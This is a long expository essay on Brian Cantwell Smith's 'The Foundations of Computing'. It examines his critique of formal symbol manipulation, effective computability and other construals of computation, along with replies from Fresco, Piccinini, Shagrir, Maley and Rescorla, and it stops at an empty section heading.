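# Brian Cantwell Smith's "The Foundations of Computing" and its critique of theories of computation

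## The question of the essay and its three tests for a theory of computation

"The Foundations of Computing" is a 2002 essay by the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith about what computation is. Smith argues that each of the standard answers fails, and ends by predicting that no theory of computation will replace them. The essay matters to the philosophy of mind as much as to computer science, because an influential view of the mind treats thinking as a kind of computing, and that view can be no clearer than its notion of computing.

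Smith came to the question as a programmer. According to Thompson's (2024) *Foreword* to Smith's last book, *Computational Reflections*, Smith left college after two years and wrote machine-language programs for physics laboratories in Canada and the United States, then went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study the politics of high technology. There he found that the computing social scientists criticised was not the computing programmers knew. He called what programmers knew "computation in the wild", and he returned to computer science to stay close to it. His 1982 doctoral thesis introduced reflection into programming languages. In 3-Lisp, the language he designed, a running program can inspect and change how it is executed. He later did research at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center and taught at Indiana, Duke and Toronto. He died in September 2025, and the book came out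 in 2026.

The essay appeared in Scheutz's (2002) collection *Computationalism*. Computationalism, also called the computational theory of mind, is the thesis that the mind, or at least cognition, is a kind of computation. Critics had complained that computationalists defined computation in purely abstract terms, as the rearranging of symbols, and so neglected bodies, real time and the surrounding world. Scheutz put the collection together in response. Its premise was that real computers, like minds, have to cope with physical implementation, interaction and meaning, so a better notion of computation might rescue the thesis. DeJohn and Dietrich, in *Subvert the Dominant Paradigm!*, nevertheless read the book as an ill-conceived attack on computationalism.

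### What computing is, before whether minds compute

Smith asks what computing is before asking whether the mind does it. People who argue about computationalism usually take the first question as settled. His example is the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that people are formal symbol manipulators, meaning that they process symbols without regard to what the symbols mean. If neither people nor computers work this way, Fodor is wrong but computationalism might still be true. An opponent who proves that human thought is not formal symbol manipulation therefore refutes computationalism only if computing is formal symbol manipulation.

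Few philosophers would dispute this ordering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* says that computationalists must explain what they mean by "computes" and then separately argue that the mind computes in that sense. In *Computationalism in the Philosophy of Mind*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini (2009) says that how much the thesis that the mind computes claims, and how much it could explain, depends on the notion of computation behind it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes a generic notion on which computation is just information processing, a stronger one that requires digital, step-by-step procedures, and others that allow analog machines.

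Smith calls each standard account of computation a construal, and he lists seven. The glosses below largely follow the course notes of the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport, Rapaport (2010), *Brian Cantwell Smith on "What Is Computing?"*

- Formal symbol manipulation: a machine handles symbols without regard to what they mean.
- Effective computability: computation is whatever a step-by-step mechanical procedure can do. Logicians study this with Turing machines, idealised devices that read and write marks on a tape.
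- Execution of an algorithm: a machine follows rules, much as a cook follows a recipe.
- Calculation of a function: a machine takes an input and produces the output that a mathematical function pairs with it.
- Digital state machine: a device moves between finitely many sharply distinct states.
- Information processing: a machine stores, transforms and displays information.
- Physical symbol systems: a machine interacts with symbols in ways that depend on their physical form.

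These seven construals pick out different things, though they can sound like one idea. For example (neither example is Smith's), a slide rule calculates products without stepping between distinct states, and a tape recorder stores and replays information without executing an algorithm in any ordinary sense. So an argument that minds are computers on one construal does not show that they are computers on another.

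Smith concludes that none of the seven succeeds, because each fails at least one of three criteria that he thinks any theory of computation must meet. Shagrir notes that Smith had named only two criteria in his earlier book *On the Origin of Objects* (1996).

The remark comes from *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), in which the philosopher Oron Shagrir accepts narrower versions of all three criteria.

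### The three criteria

The empirical criterion requires a theory to do justice to "computation in the wild", Smith's phrase for the whole range of real computing practice, machines and software. In *An Analysis of the Criteria for Evaluating Adequate Theories of Computation*, Fresco (2008) uses the word processor OpenOffice Writer as an example, saying that the theory should account for how people build and maintain the program and how they use it every day.

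An example shows how much Smith asks of a theory. Someone opens a letter, corrects a date, undoes a mistake and prints two copies. The mathematics of Turing machines settles some facts about this, such as which operations any program could carry out. A theory that satisfied Smith would also have to explain what makes a pattern of charges in memory a letter, and what makes it the same letter after the correction. It would have to account for how the program was built, where people use "the program" to mean both the text a programmer wrote and the quite different machine instructions a compiler translated it into. It would have to explain error, since anyone who reports a bug during maintenance assumes a difference between what the software does and what it ought to do. It would also have to cover everyday use, in which the program may run all afternoon without producing a final output because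 it is waiting for a person's next keystroke.

Smith's conceptual criterion requires a theory of computation to explain the notions it relies on. A theorist who defines computing in terms of interpretation, representation or semantics (the relation between symbols and what they mean) must therefore explain those notions. Every science takes some of its terms from elsewhere, usually without harm, but Smith thinks the case of computing is worse because the explanation can become circular. Many theorists use meaning to explain computation, while many others hope that computation will explain meaning. For example, one may be told that a symbol in a machine stands for a bank balance because the program interprets it that way, and then that interpreting is a computation over symbols. Avoiding this circle requires explaining one of the two without relying on the other.

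Shagrir's narrower version requires a theorist only to show how computation relates to representation and meaning, because explaining those notions themselves is even harder than explaining computation. This seems a reasonable division of labour. It helps less if the theorist also defines computing partly in terms of representation, as Shagrir does, because the definition then depends on an account of representation that doesn't rely on computation.

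The cognitive criterion requires a theory of computation to provide what Smith, as quoted by Shagrir, calls an "intelligible foundation for the computational theory of mind". To be intelligible, the foundation must make clear what computationalism would amount to, so that people can find out whether it is true, though the foundation need not make it true.

This criterion also bears on theorising, since theorising is something minds do. If minds compute, then working out a theory of computation is itself computing, and the theory applies to the activity that produced it. For example, a theorist might conclude that computing is the manipulation of symbols without regard to their meaning. If computationalism is true, the theorist reached that conclusion by manipulating symbols in that way, and the theory must still allow the conclusion to be about computers. Smith therefore asks what theories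 would be like if minds worked as a given account of computing implies, and whether the account would still be tenable if it were a theory of that kind.

### Do the criteria ask too much?

Fresco thinks they do, and that Smith is pessimistic largely because his criteria are so demanding. He objects to the empirical criterion, arguing that a theory of computation need not capture every aspect of every new technology. He borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's treatment of games, which share no single essence but overlap in many ways, like the members of a family. A theory could begin with Turing machines, desktop computers and compilers, and then extend to parallel machines, expert systems or molecular computers if they are similar enough. If someone refutes such a theory, the right response is to develop a better one, as Karl Popper held for science generally.

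Part of this is surely right. A theory of computing doesn't have to explain the colour of a word processor's menus, just as a biologist doesn't have to explain every feature of every animal. No theory could meet the empirical criterion if it required that kind of completeness. But Smith could answer that he is asking about general kinds of fact, such as that programs have users, versions and errors, and not about the details of one product.

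Under the family-resemblance proposal, a theorist still has to say which resemblances count, because anything resembles anything else in some respect. The philosopher John Searle suggested that the activity inside an ordinary wall could count as an implementation of the WordStar word processor, and Fresco wants to exclude the wall. He also proposes a "dichotomy criterion", by which a theory must clearly separate things that compute from things that do not, though he allows for borderline cases. And he describes computation as the "defining essence of computers". These positions are hard to reconcile with Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance. A principle that includes the desktop computer and excludes the wall would be a good part of the theory Smith was looking for, and a list that grows with each new product would not provide one.

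A simpler way to make the empirical criterion easier to meet is to explain fewer kinds of computation. In a comment on The Brains Blog's *The Coming of "The Age of Significance"?*, a post about Smith's larger project, the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa observes that Smith wants to cover nearly everything that anyone has seriously counted as computation, and that such a broad choice leads to strange results. An analog computer is not a counterexample to a theory meant to explain only Turing's notion. I find no good reply to this on the empirical criterion alone, because nobody is obliged to explain everything that goes by one name.

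In discussing the cognitive criterion, Smith holds that the only compelling reason to think minds might be computers is that both deal in symbols, meaning and information. A theorist who studies something without those features may produce a tidy theory, but must then give computationalists another reason to care about it.

Fresco's case against the cognitive criterion is stronger. He argues that whether computationalism is true has no bearing on whether a theory of computation is adequate. Computationalists claim that minds are computers in whatever way computers are computers, so any reflexive consequences are theirs to deal with. He adds that the criterion is irrelevant if computationalism is false and blocks every theory in advance if computationalism is true. In the second case, nobody could trust a judgement on a theory of computing before settling what that theory implies about making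 judgements.

Smith can meet the first half of the dilemma. Nobody yet knows whether computationalism is true, and until someone does, a test that matters only if it is true still matters. Fresco's own example suggests this. He imagines a theory on which computers can follow rules only unconsciously. People plainly follow some rules consciously, so the theory and computationalism cannot both be true. Fresco objects to using computationalism to judge the theory, and he is right that the conflict does not show which of the two is false. But anyone who noticed the conflict by asking Smith's question would still have learned something about both.

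Fresco seems to be right about the second half, at least if Smith means that reflexive questions must come first. A theory of eyesight applies to the eyes of the scientists who test it, but they did not have to finish the theory before trusting what they saw. Reflexivity does rule out a theory that implies nobody could have arrived at it. Read that way, the cognitive criterion can eliminate a candidate theory without preventing the search for one.

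Fresco also complains that Smith asks too little, and he prefers a list of criteria drawn from Piccinini. By these criteria, whether a system computes should be a matter of fact, not of free interpretation. The theory should explain a computer's behaviour. It should classify digital computers as computing systems but exclude planetary systems and stomachs, and it should distinguish the powers of a logic gate, a pocket calculator and a programmable machine. It should also explain miscomputation. If a machine is computing a function *F* on an input *I*, and *F*(*I*) = *O*₁, the machine miscomputes when it produces a different output *O*₂. Fresco also counts crashes, in which the machine produces no output, as miscomputation, and he points out that programmers spend much of their working day preventing and handling such failures.

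Smith could fairly say that his empirical criterion already covers miscomputation, since debugging is part of computing in practice. It is harder to say where the standard of correctness comes from. The circuits of a faulty machine obey the laws of physics just as those of a sound one do, so a description of what they do will not by itself reveal a mistake. Smith would probably look to what the machine's states mean and what people use it for. Piccinini looks instead to the mechanism's function, roughly as pumping blood is the function of a heart, and argues that a computer can compute wrongly whether or not it represents anything. If he is right, a theorist can explain error without first explaining meaning, which leaves less to explain under Smith's conceptual criterion. Requiring a theory to account for miscomputation does not settle which view is correct.

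A theorist's initial choice of what to include as computing and what to exclude also shapes the resulting theory. Shagrir shows this with two conflicting descriptions of computation. The logician Kurt Gödel described mechanical procedures as operating on the outward structure of formulas without regard to their meaning. The neuroscientists Terrence Sejnowski and Christof Koch and the philosopher Patricia Churchland wrote that computational explanations of the brain, unlike merely mechanical ones, refer to the information that physical signals carry. Shagrir traces the disagreement to what each contrasted with computing. Gödel emphasized the disregard for meaning because he was contrasting mechanical procedures with mathematical insight, while the other three were contrasting computation with the brain's chemistry and electricity, which made its reference to content stand out.

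## Why formal symbol manipulation fails as an account of computing

The formal symbol manipulation construal, like Gödel's picture of a mechanical procedure, comes from logic. A logician who has written "P" and "if P then Q" may write "Q" underneath. One can check this step without knowing what P and Q mean, by looking at whether the right marks are in the right places. But the rule is useful because of a fact about meaning, that if the first two sentences are true, so is the third.

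Fodor thought this could explain how a physical thing reasons. Kuczynski (2006), in *Two Concepts of "Form" and the So-Called Computational Theory of Mind*, sets out the reasoning before attacking it. Brains obey the laws of physics, which apply equally to good and bad inferences, yet people's thoughts mostly follow one another sensibly. An engineer can build a device in which the shapes of "P" and "if P then Q" cause "Q" to appear, so that a purely physical process produces a valid inference. Fodor proposed that thinking works like this. On his view, inferring "Fred is either an elephant or an aardvark" from "Fred is an elephant" is a computation, because the step would work for any other animals too. Inferring "Fred is an animal" is not, because that step depends on what "elephant" means.

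The construal therefore claims that a computer's symbols have both meanings and syntactic properties (their shapes and arrangement), but that only the syntactic properties have effects. Fresco (2013) states these two claims together in *A critical survey of some competing accounts of concrete digital computation*, and quotes Fodor's version, that "representations have their causal consequences in virtue of their form". The philosopher John Haugeland's motto was that if you take care of the syntax, "the semantics will take care of ...". Fodor and Haugeland still thought the symbols needed meanings. Fodor held that there is no computation without representation, and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, another leading proponent, required symbols that actually have an interpretation, not ones that merely could have one.

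### Meaning in the definition

In Fresco's account of the essay, Smith first argues that the definition of computing as formal symbol manipulation depends on the symbols having meanings, though he grants that the process might run without regard to them. The definition, "manipulating symbols independently of their interpretation", is vacuous unless the symbols have an interpretation. Anyone who defines computing this way therefore needs a theory of semantics and, more broadly, of intentionality, the property of being about something.

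Smith had made the point years earlier in Xerox PARC's *The Computational Claim on Mind* (1984), lecture notes for a course on 3-Lisp. Treating a symbol formally means going by its shape and disregarding what it refers to. Smith's example is an eggplant, which has a shape but would be hard to treat formally because it has no meaning to disregard.

In the notes, Smith also explains why he thought meaning belonged in the definition of computing. He imagines inviting people to see his new computer, which calculates trajectories, then unveiling a car and driving away. The guests protest that it is a car, not a computer. Following rules and being equivalent to a Turing machine are not tests that exclude the car, because it does follow rules and the philosopher Hilary Putnam had shown that just about everything is equivalent to some Turing machine. Smith argues that the guests are right because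 people explain a car in terms of combustion, forces and heat, without taking any part of it to represent anything. An electronic fuel-injection circuit is a borderline case, because engineers take its voltages to represent throttle opening and load pressure and explain its design in those terms.

Smith wanted a notion of computation narrow enough that saying the mind computes would be informative, but not so narrow that computationalism might turn out false for uninteresting reasons. He required interpretation to keep the notion from being empty, but he saw that the requirement could itself become empty if people used the word loosely, as when they say they "interpret" a steering wheel as a device for turning corners. He wanted something stricter, more like the relation between a sentence and the situation it describes. He admitted that he could not yet say what that relation was, and that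 he had put unexplained semantic terms into the foundations of computer science.

The argument is persuasive against this one construal, and proponents have largely conceded its premise. Pylyshyn told Fresco that the computational theory of mind had always lacked an account of what makes a symbol represent, say, a particular daisy. He thought there must at least be some causal or lawlike dependence between the daisy and the symbol.

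DeJohn and Dietrich nevertheless accuse Smith of unfairly changing the requirements for a theory of computation. They write that asking such a theory to include a theory of semantics is like faulting the theory of gravity for not explaining why people build airplanes as they do. The comparison is poor because their own definition of computational explanation mentions interpretation, while physicists define gravity without mentioning airplanes. They hold that to explain a system as computing a function *F*, one must be able to interpret its initial state as the input to *F* and its final state as the output.

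They could reply that this kind of interpretation is harmless, since it only matches physical states to the arguments and values of a mathematical function. The philosopher Frances Egan has similarly proposed that computing involves only mathematical representation. But numbers are abstract, and as Smith points out in *Computational Reflections*, no machine can touch one. Machines rearrange numerals, so even the statement that a machine adds presupposes a relation between numerals and numbers, which still has to be explained. Smith's second example is inside the machine, where programmers divide memory into a program and the data it works on. Changing the contents of either part can change what the machine does, and nothing in the bits themselves marks one part as instructions.

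These examples show that people need semantics to describe what computers do in the usual way. Whether a machine needs semantics to compute is a separate question, and in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems* (2009), the philosopher Vincent Müller argues that it does not. When a washing machine displays "End", the word means something to its owner but nothing to the machine. A computer goes through certain steps because someone has set its switches that way, not because it understands its program as a person understands an instruction. In this respect, Müller says, it is no different from a vending machine that takes coins and releases a can.

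Müller is probably right about the causes of the machine's behaviour. But the comparison with the vending machine raises the same problem as Smith's car. If a computer is a device in which switches change other switches, a theorist still has to say what makes it a computer, without appealing to what the switches stand for. Müller answers that the computer sorts physical states into types, such as charge and no charge, and operates on them by type. Smith's argument leaves room for this sort of answer, and shows only that a theorist who gives it is no longer talking about symbols in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense.

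### Five meanings of "formal"

So far "formal" has meant "without regard to meaning". Smith thinks people use the word in several senses without noticing, and he denies that computing is formal in any of them. In *Brian Cantwell Smith on "What Is Computing?"*, Rapaport lists five senses: independent of semantics, syntactic, determinate, mathematical, and formal as a method of analysis.

A process can be formal in the syntactic sense, depending on the grammar of its symbols, without being independent of their meaning, though people often equate the two. Kuczynski makes a related argument. He thinks Fodor's explanation of reasoning conflates two meanings of "form", grammatical structure and physical shape. In a language just like English except that "and" and "or" had swapped meanings, the sentence "if Fred is an elephant, then Fred is an elephant or Fred is a chipmunk" would look the same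 as it does in English but would not be a logical truth. A word's shape therefore doesn't determine whether it functions as "or". Kuczynski concludes that syntax is part of semantics, and that a device driven by shape alone is not driven by syntax.

That conclusion seems too strong for computers, even if it holds for English. Müller objects that Kuczynski overlooks the possibility of describing one machine at several levels. At a level between the physics and the meanings, a state counts as a 0 or a 1 because of how the rest of the machine responds to it. This gives the machine a kind of syntax, but nobody could tell from that syntax which gate means "or".

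A determinate process has no vagueness. The usual example is a digital machine, whose every state is clearly one thing or another. In his Xerox PARC notes, Smith gives a counterexample to the idea that computing must be determinate. He imagines a machine for space engineers in which a program sets up analog circuits so that their continuously varying voltages behave like three bodies moving under gravity. He thinks people would call it a computer, as they already do with simpler analog devices.

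The mathematical and methodological senses of "formal" are easier to dismiss, because both confuse a thing with the way people study it. Computer scientists use abstract mathematics to describe machines, but physicists also use it to describe planets, and planets are not mathematical objects. For the methodological sense, Rapaport suggests that Smith may have had in mind something like Herbert Simon's way of analysing a complex system into nested parts. The fact that people can analyse a system this way is little evidence of whether the system itself is formal. In his 1984 notes, Smith similarly distinguishes a computation that models rush-hour traffic in Boston from the traffic itself.

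Independence from semantics is the sense that matters most for Fodor, and Smith's case against it does not rest on definitions.

### Machines that act on what their symbols are about

On the formal symbol manipulation construal, symbols are inside the machine and their referents, the things they refer to, are outside it. The machine manipulates the symbols, and an interpretation links them to their referents without affecting either. Smith thinks this misdescribes real computers. He calls real computing processes "participatory" and describes "complex paths of causal interaction between and among symbols and referents", in a passage that the computer scientist Susan Stepney quotes in her review of Scheutz's collection. Computers take input from the world, act on the world and are part of it. As Rapaport summarises the point, some of their internal symbols refer to other internal symbols,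 and external symbols can refer to what is inside them.

A mail program, which is not Smith's example, shows what he means. If a mailbox holds 212 messages, the program stores the numeral 212 and displays it beside the word "Inbox". The numeral refers to messages in the same machine, and when the owner deletes one, the program erases it and changes the numeral to 211. The program might also send the owner a warning when the mailbox reaches 250 messages. If the warning says "Your mailbox holds 250 messages", it becomes false when it arrives, because it is message 251. The picture of symbols and the things they refer to as two separate realms fits well enough for a program that stores the number of planets, since nothing the program does to that numeral changes the solar system.

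A defender of formal symbol manipulation can accept all of this. To count the messages, the program adds one each time it finds the pattern of characters that marks the start of a message. If somebody pastes that pattern into the body of a message, a badly written program will count one message as two, because it responds to the shape of the characters and not to whether a message begins there. The program has access to the referents, but it still works without regard to meaning, as the construal requires.

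This reply is correct, but it gives up part of the original claim. As Smith states the standard condition in the Xerox PARC notes, a computer cannot behave in virtue of what its symbols refer to. The mail program does, because its numeral refers to messages, the messages are patterns in memory, and the program responds to those patterns. Only the relation between the two, the fact that the numeral is *about* the messages, has no effect. So the defender can still claim that aboutness has no causal effect in any single step, but not that referents have none.

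The remaining claim, that computers respond to physical properties and not to meaning, is very likely true. But it is also true of car engines, and presumably of nerve cells, which respond to chemicals and voltages and not to what those signify, so it can't explain what sets computing apart. Nor does it show that a computer is cut off from the world, although people have often drawn that conclusion from the word "formal".

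Some of those who thought of computers as symbol processors had never separated symbols from their referents. Allen Newell, who proposed the physical symbol systems construal with Simon, defined symbols partly by their connection to what they designate. According to Fresco, Newell's definition is that a symbol *X* designates a thing *Y*, relative to a process *P*, if *P*'s behaviour depends on *Y* when *P* takes *X* as its input. In the mail program, *X* could be the memory address of a message, *Y* the message, and *P* the routine that displays it. The routine is entirely mechanical, and what it displays depends on the message. Participation is therefore a good objection to the picture of two realms, but only a weak objection to the idea that computers process symbols mechanically.

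Newell's definition does not supply the theory of meaning that Smith wants. Suppose the mail program crashes after erasing a message but before updating its numeral. The numeral is still 212, but there are 211 messages, so it is wrong. It can be wrong only if it is still about the mailbox, even though at that moment it no longer depends on what the mailbox holds. In 1984 Smith sketched how an account of meaning might deal with this. He began with tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age but are so closely tied to its growth that they cannot express anything hypothetical. He then imagined separating a sign from what it signifies while the regularities of the world keep the two roughly coordinated. Error and negation become possible once the two can fail to match. Although this was only a sketch, it shows why causal contact between symbols and referents does not provide the theory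 of meaning that his first argument called for.

### Can computing do without representation?

The most developed attempt to avoid that debt is Piccinini's mechanistic account. In Fodor's construal, symbols have meanings that don't affect what the machine does, whereas Piccinini leaves out the meanings. In Fresco's version for digital computers, a physical system computes if it manipulates strings of digits according to a rule, and what it does depends only on each digit's type and place in the string. A digit here is a state that the machine can distinguish from other states, and it need not stand for a number or anything else.

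Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, builds up the general version in stages. A mechanism is a set of parts whose organised activities produce some phenomenon. Some mechanisms also have a function in the sense of a purpose, as the heart does, while the mechanism that makes some eyes green has none. Computing systems are those mechanisms whose function is to process their "vehicles", the states that the rule applies to, in a medium-independent way. This means roughly that the rule concerns only certain differences between the vehicles and not what they are made of. A rule is any mapping from inputs, and possibly internal states, to outputs:

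*f* : *I* × *S* → *O*

where *I* is the set of inputs, *S* the set of internal states and *O* the set of outputs. A pocket calculator qualifies because its circuits respond only to the difference between two voltage levels, and its function is to turn some patterns of levels into others. A stomach, to take a contrasting case, does not qualify, because digestion depends on the chemistry of the food.

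If this account works, Smith's first argument is sound but applies only to formal symbol manipulation, which cannot be defined without semantics. Defining computing without semantics may still be possible, because Piccinini does not define it as manipulation that ignores meaning. Smith would probably question the word "function" next. A calculator has its function because people wanted sums done, and wanting is an intentional state. Piccinini would need to explain the functions of artefacts without relying on what people have in mind, or accept that intentionality comes in through the users. Even if he accepted that, the machine's own states would not need to represent anything.

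Shagrir defends a semantic view, on which computing depends partly on what a system's states represent. Its defenders often argue from devices that fit two computational descriptions at once. One such device has two inputs and one output, each of which can be at a low, medium or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

| Inputs | Output | Only high counts as 1 | Medium and high count as 1 |
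|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, medium | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, low | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If only the high voltage counts as 1, the device computes "and", because its output is 1 only when both inputs are. If the medium voltage also counts as 1, the same device computes "or". The physics is the same either way, so something else must determine which function the device computes. On the semantic view, what the voltages represent helps determine this.

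This would give Smith a reason to bring in meaning that, unlike his first argument, does not depend on how anyone defines a formal symbol. But Piccinini has a reply. According to Müller, he holds that a computational state is determined by its function in the whole organism or machine. If the output goes to a lamp that lights only at high voltage, the difference between medium and low voltage has no further effect, and the device is working as an "and" gate whether or not the lamp means anything. If the output also goes to a second lamp that lights at medium voltage and above, the mechanist can say that the device computes both functions. That answer seems acceptable, so the example doesn't force anyone to adopt the semantic view.

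Maley raises a different objection to the mechanistic account. Its notion of a rule is so broad that a lawn sprinkler follows one, with water pressure and nozzle position as inputs and a jet of a certain speed as output. The account therefore relies mainly on medium independence to exclude things that do not compute. Maley distinguishes two ways to understand medium independence and argues that both fail, because the first counts too many things as computing and the second leaves no way to show that a brain computes without assuming so at the start.

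One problem is that a physical mechanism cannot process a bare "1" or "0". It processes something like a voltage between 4.5 and 5.5 volts, so a rule stated in 1s and 0s also needs a mapping from those digits to physical quantities, and Maley finds no such mapping in the account. This is easy to overlook with a calculator because its engineers chose the mapping, but nobody chose one for neurons.

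If this criticism is right, the best-known way to avoid Smith's first argument fails, although other accounts of computing without representation might still work. Maley proposes combining some of Piccinini's ideas with a representational account. This approach again requires the theory of representation that Pylyshyn said was missing, and Maley acknowledges that nobody has yet produced a complete one.

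## How effective computability, digital state machines and information processing fare

Maley complains that somebody has to connect 1s and 0s to physical quantities. A similar complaint applies to computability theory, the mathematics behind the effective computability construal. Smith accepts its theorems but thinks theorists have misunderstood what the theorems are about.

### Marks and numbers

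A Turing machine has a tape of squares, each blank or containing one symbol from a finite list, and a head that looks at one square at a time. The head is always in one of finitely many states. For each combination of state and symbol, a finite table gives either the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, or an instruction to stop. Alan Turing introduced these machines in 1936. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* quotes his later claim that they can do anything one could describe as "rule of thumb" or "purely mechanical". If he was right, proving that no Turing machine can do a job proves that no mechanical procedure can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that he devised them to prove that no general method decides which formulas of logic are provable. Another famous result is that no procedure can tell,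 for every program and input, whether the program will ever halt.

On the usual account, the marks on a Turing machine's tape represent numbers, and the machine calculates a function of numbers by turning some marks into others. According to Rapaport's notes, Smith holds that the theory instead uses numbers to represent marks, much as a physicist uses the number 3 to describe a mass of three kilograms.

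A small example, not taken from Smith, shows the difference. A machine doubles the three strokes on a tape to six. In one common notation, *n* strokes stand for the number *n*, so the machine has turned 3 into 6. In another, *n* + 1 strokes stand for *n*, so that a single stroke can stand for zero, and the machine has turned 2 into 5. A theorist who wants to prove something about the machine also needs a mathematical description of the tape itself. One method assigns the prime numbers 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on to the squares in order, and multiplies the primes of the squares that contain strokes. The tape's code is then 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 at the start and 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 30,030 at the end.

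| | Three strokes | Six strokes |
|---|---|---|
| Number meant, if *n* strokes stand for *n* | 3 | 6 |
| Number meant, if *n* + 1 strokes stand for *n* | 2 | 5 |
| Theorist's code for the tape | 30 | 30,030 |

The code 30 describes where the three strokes are. No user of the machine means 30 by them, and the code stays the same whichever notation the user has in mind. A theorem about which codes a machine can reach from which others is therefore about arrangements of marks.

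Smith then argues that a machine can respond to marks and change them only as physical things. In the wording Rapaport reports, computability theory describes how "patches of the world in one physical configuration" can change into another, and is a mathematical theory of "the flow of causality". It covers what a machine can do to marks but not what they mean. Smith holds that computing also involves meaning, so he concludes that this is not a theory of computation.

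In his last book, *Computational Reflections*, Smith also argues that the limits in the theory come from mechanisms. Mathematicians can define the computable functions without mentioning machines by building them from a few simple functions, such as the successor function, which adds one. Smith asks why successor belongs among these starting functions when a function that gives 1 or 0 according to whether a program halts does not. Answering that successor is easy to calculate would be circular, because the halting function would be easy too if it were a starting function. Smith thinks successor seems easy because a simple mechanism can turn one ordinary numeral into the next. He makes a similar point about time. A paper chart showing every step of a computation side by side would not count as running it, which would be hard to explain if computation were purely abstract.

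Several quite different definitions of computability, including Turing's and one by the logician Alonzo Church, pick out exactly the same functions. This is good evidence that the boundary between computable and uncomputable functions is not arbitrary. But it doesn't show that the boundary is independent of mechanisms, because all these definitions start from operations that a person could carry out with pencil and paper.

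### Is it a theory of causality?

Piccinini thinks Smith is wrong about computability theory. In the introduction to his planned longer work, *The Age of Significance*, Smith writes that computability theory "is not a theory of computation at all". Responding on The Brains Blog, Piccinini calls the theory the deepest and most important body of knowledge anyone has about computation. He also complains that Smith presents the physical character of computing as his own discovery, although the physicist Rolf Landauer had been making the point since at least the 1960s with the slogan "computation is physical".

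The complaint about Landauer is fair, but it has no bearing on the reversal of marks and numbers. Landauer's slogan is about computing, whereas Smith's claim is about what the numbers in a mathematical theory stand for. Someone could agree that every computer is a physical object and still think the marks in it represent numbers.

Piccinini's main point is harder to answer. Programmers know from the halting theorem that no tool can determine, for every program, whether it will run forever. That is knowledge about computing on anyone's view. Computability theory can be a theory of computation without being a complete one, just as anatomy is knowledge of animals even though it omits their behaviour. Smith's later remarks fit this milder verdict better than "not at all", since he says studying mechanisms alone leaves many questions unanswered but is useful to people who build computers.

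"Causality" also seems too broad a word for the subject. Turing's original argument concerned a human clerk calculating on paper. In *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, Rescorla (2007) lists the limits on human perception and memory that Turing relied on. The clerk can recognise only finitely many arrangements of symbols at a glance and has only finitely many relevant states of mind. The clerk's state and the symbols in view determine what happens next. The clerk can change only symbols in view, and each new square the clerk looks at must be within a fixed distance of the previous ones. The logician Robin Gandy pointed out that a machine could conceivably print any number of symbols at once, which no clerk could do.

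The notion of effective computability may since have moved closer to Smith's. Shagrir, in *Effective Computation by Human and Machine*, argues that computer scientists today understand it in terms of finite machines rather than human calculators. Even so, the theory allows unlimited tape and time and ignores friction, heat and wear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes the theory as dealing with computation in the abstract, and places the relation between abstract and physical computation outside it. Smith would say that the theory still abstracts from physical things. So does geometry, which began with the measurement of land and has theorems that still hold of fields, but few people would call it a theory of land. At most, computability theory describes one kind of causal process, in which a device rearranges distinct marks step by step.

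### Rescorla's circle

Rescorla reaches a conclusion close to Smith's by a different argument. He accepts that Turing machines can compute every function of numbers that people can compute mechanically, and that Turing may have explained what it is to manipulate strings of marks mechanically. But he denies that Turing explained what it is to compute with *numbers*, because that depends on how the marks represent them.

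The choice of notation matters far more than the difference between 3 and 2 suggests. Suppose someone numbers all programs and adopts a notation in which strings with an even number of strokes name the programs that halt, in ascending order, while strings with an odd number name those that don't. A machine could then decide whether any given program halts by checking whether its name has an even number of strokes. Rescorla's example uses provability in arithmetic instead of halting, but it works the same way. Smith also remarks in *Computational Reflections* that the halting problem becomes trivial if anything may represent anything.

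This is cheating, since nobody could work out which program four strokes name without first knowing which programs halt. Rescorla therefore requires the notation to be computable, meaning that a mechanical procedure can determine which number each numeral stands for. This requirement makes the definition cover the right functions but also makes it circular, because a computable function of numbers is now defined as one that a machine can compute in a computable notation.

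A theorist might try to avoid the problem by choosing one notation, such as *n* strokes for *n*. Rescorla replies that people have calculated in Roman numerals, in decimals and in the Babylonians' base 60, so a definition tied to one notation misses what all these calculations have in common. The philosopher Stewart Shapiro has a more promising solution. He requires only that a machine be able to get from the numeral for any number to the numeral for the next. This condition mentions only operations on marks, so it is not circular, and it excludes the cheating notation. Rescorla grants that it comes close, but objects that it fails for notations with several numerals for one number, and that people really want a notation to let them tell which number a numeral denotes. The second objection is not decisive, because being able to count up to a numeral may be most of what it is to know which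 number it stands for. If so, Shapiro's condition explains why a notation is readable.

Turing's analysis needs a further condition on how marks relate to numbers, whether or not the circularity can be avoided. This supports Smith's view that the mathematics of marks alone is not a full account of calculating.

Rescorla does not support the other half of Smith's claim. Shapiro holds that, strictly speaking, only functions of strings are computable, because people and machines handle only marks. Rescorla calls this a fallacy, comparable to concluding that people perceive only their own ideas because ideas mediate perception. Children who learn long multiplication learn to compute the product of two numbers, using numerals to do so.

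The proof of the halting theorem uses both of the relations between numbers and marks that Smith treats as alternatives. A theorist assigns a number to each program, so numbers represent arrangements of marks, as Smith says. The theorist then asks what a machine would do with a numeral for that number on its tape, so the marks also represent a number. Smith was right to notice the first relation, which the usual account neglects, but wrong to present it as a replacement for the second.

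### Digital state machines

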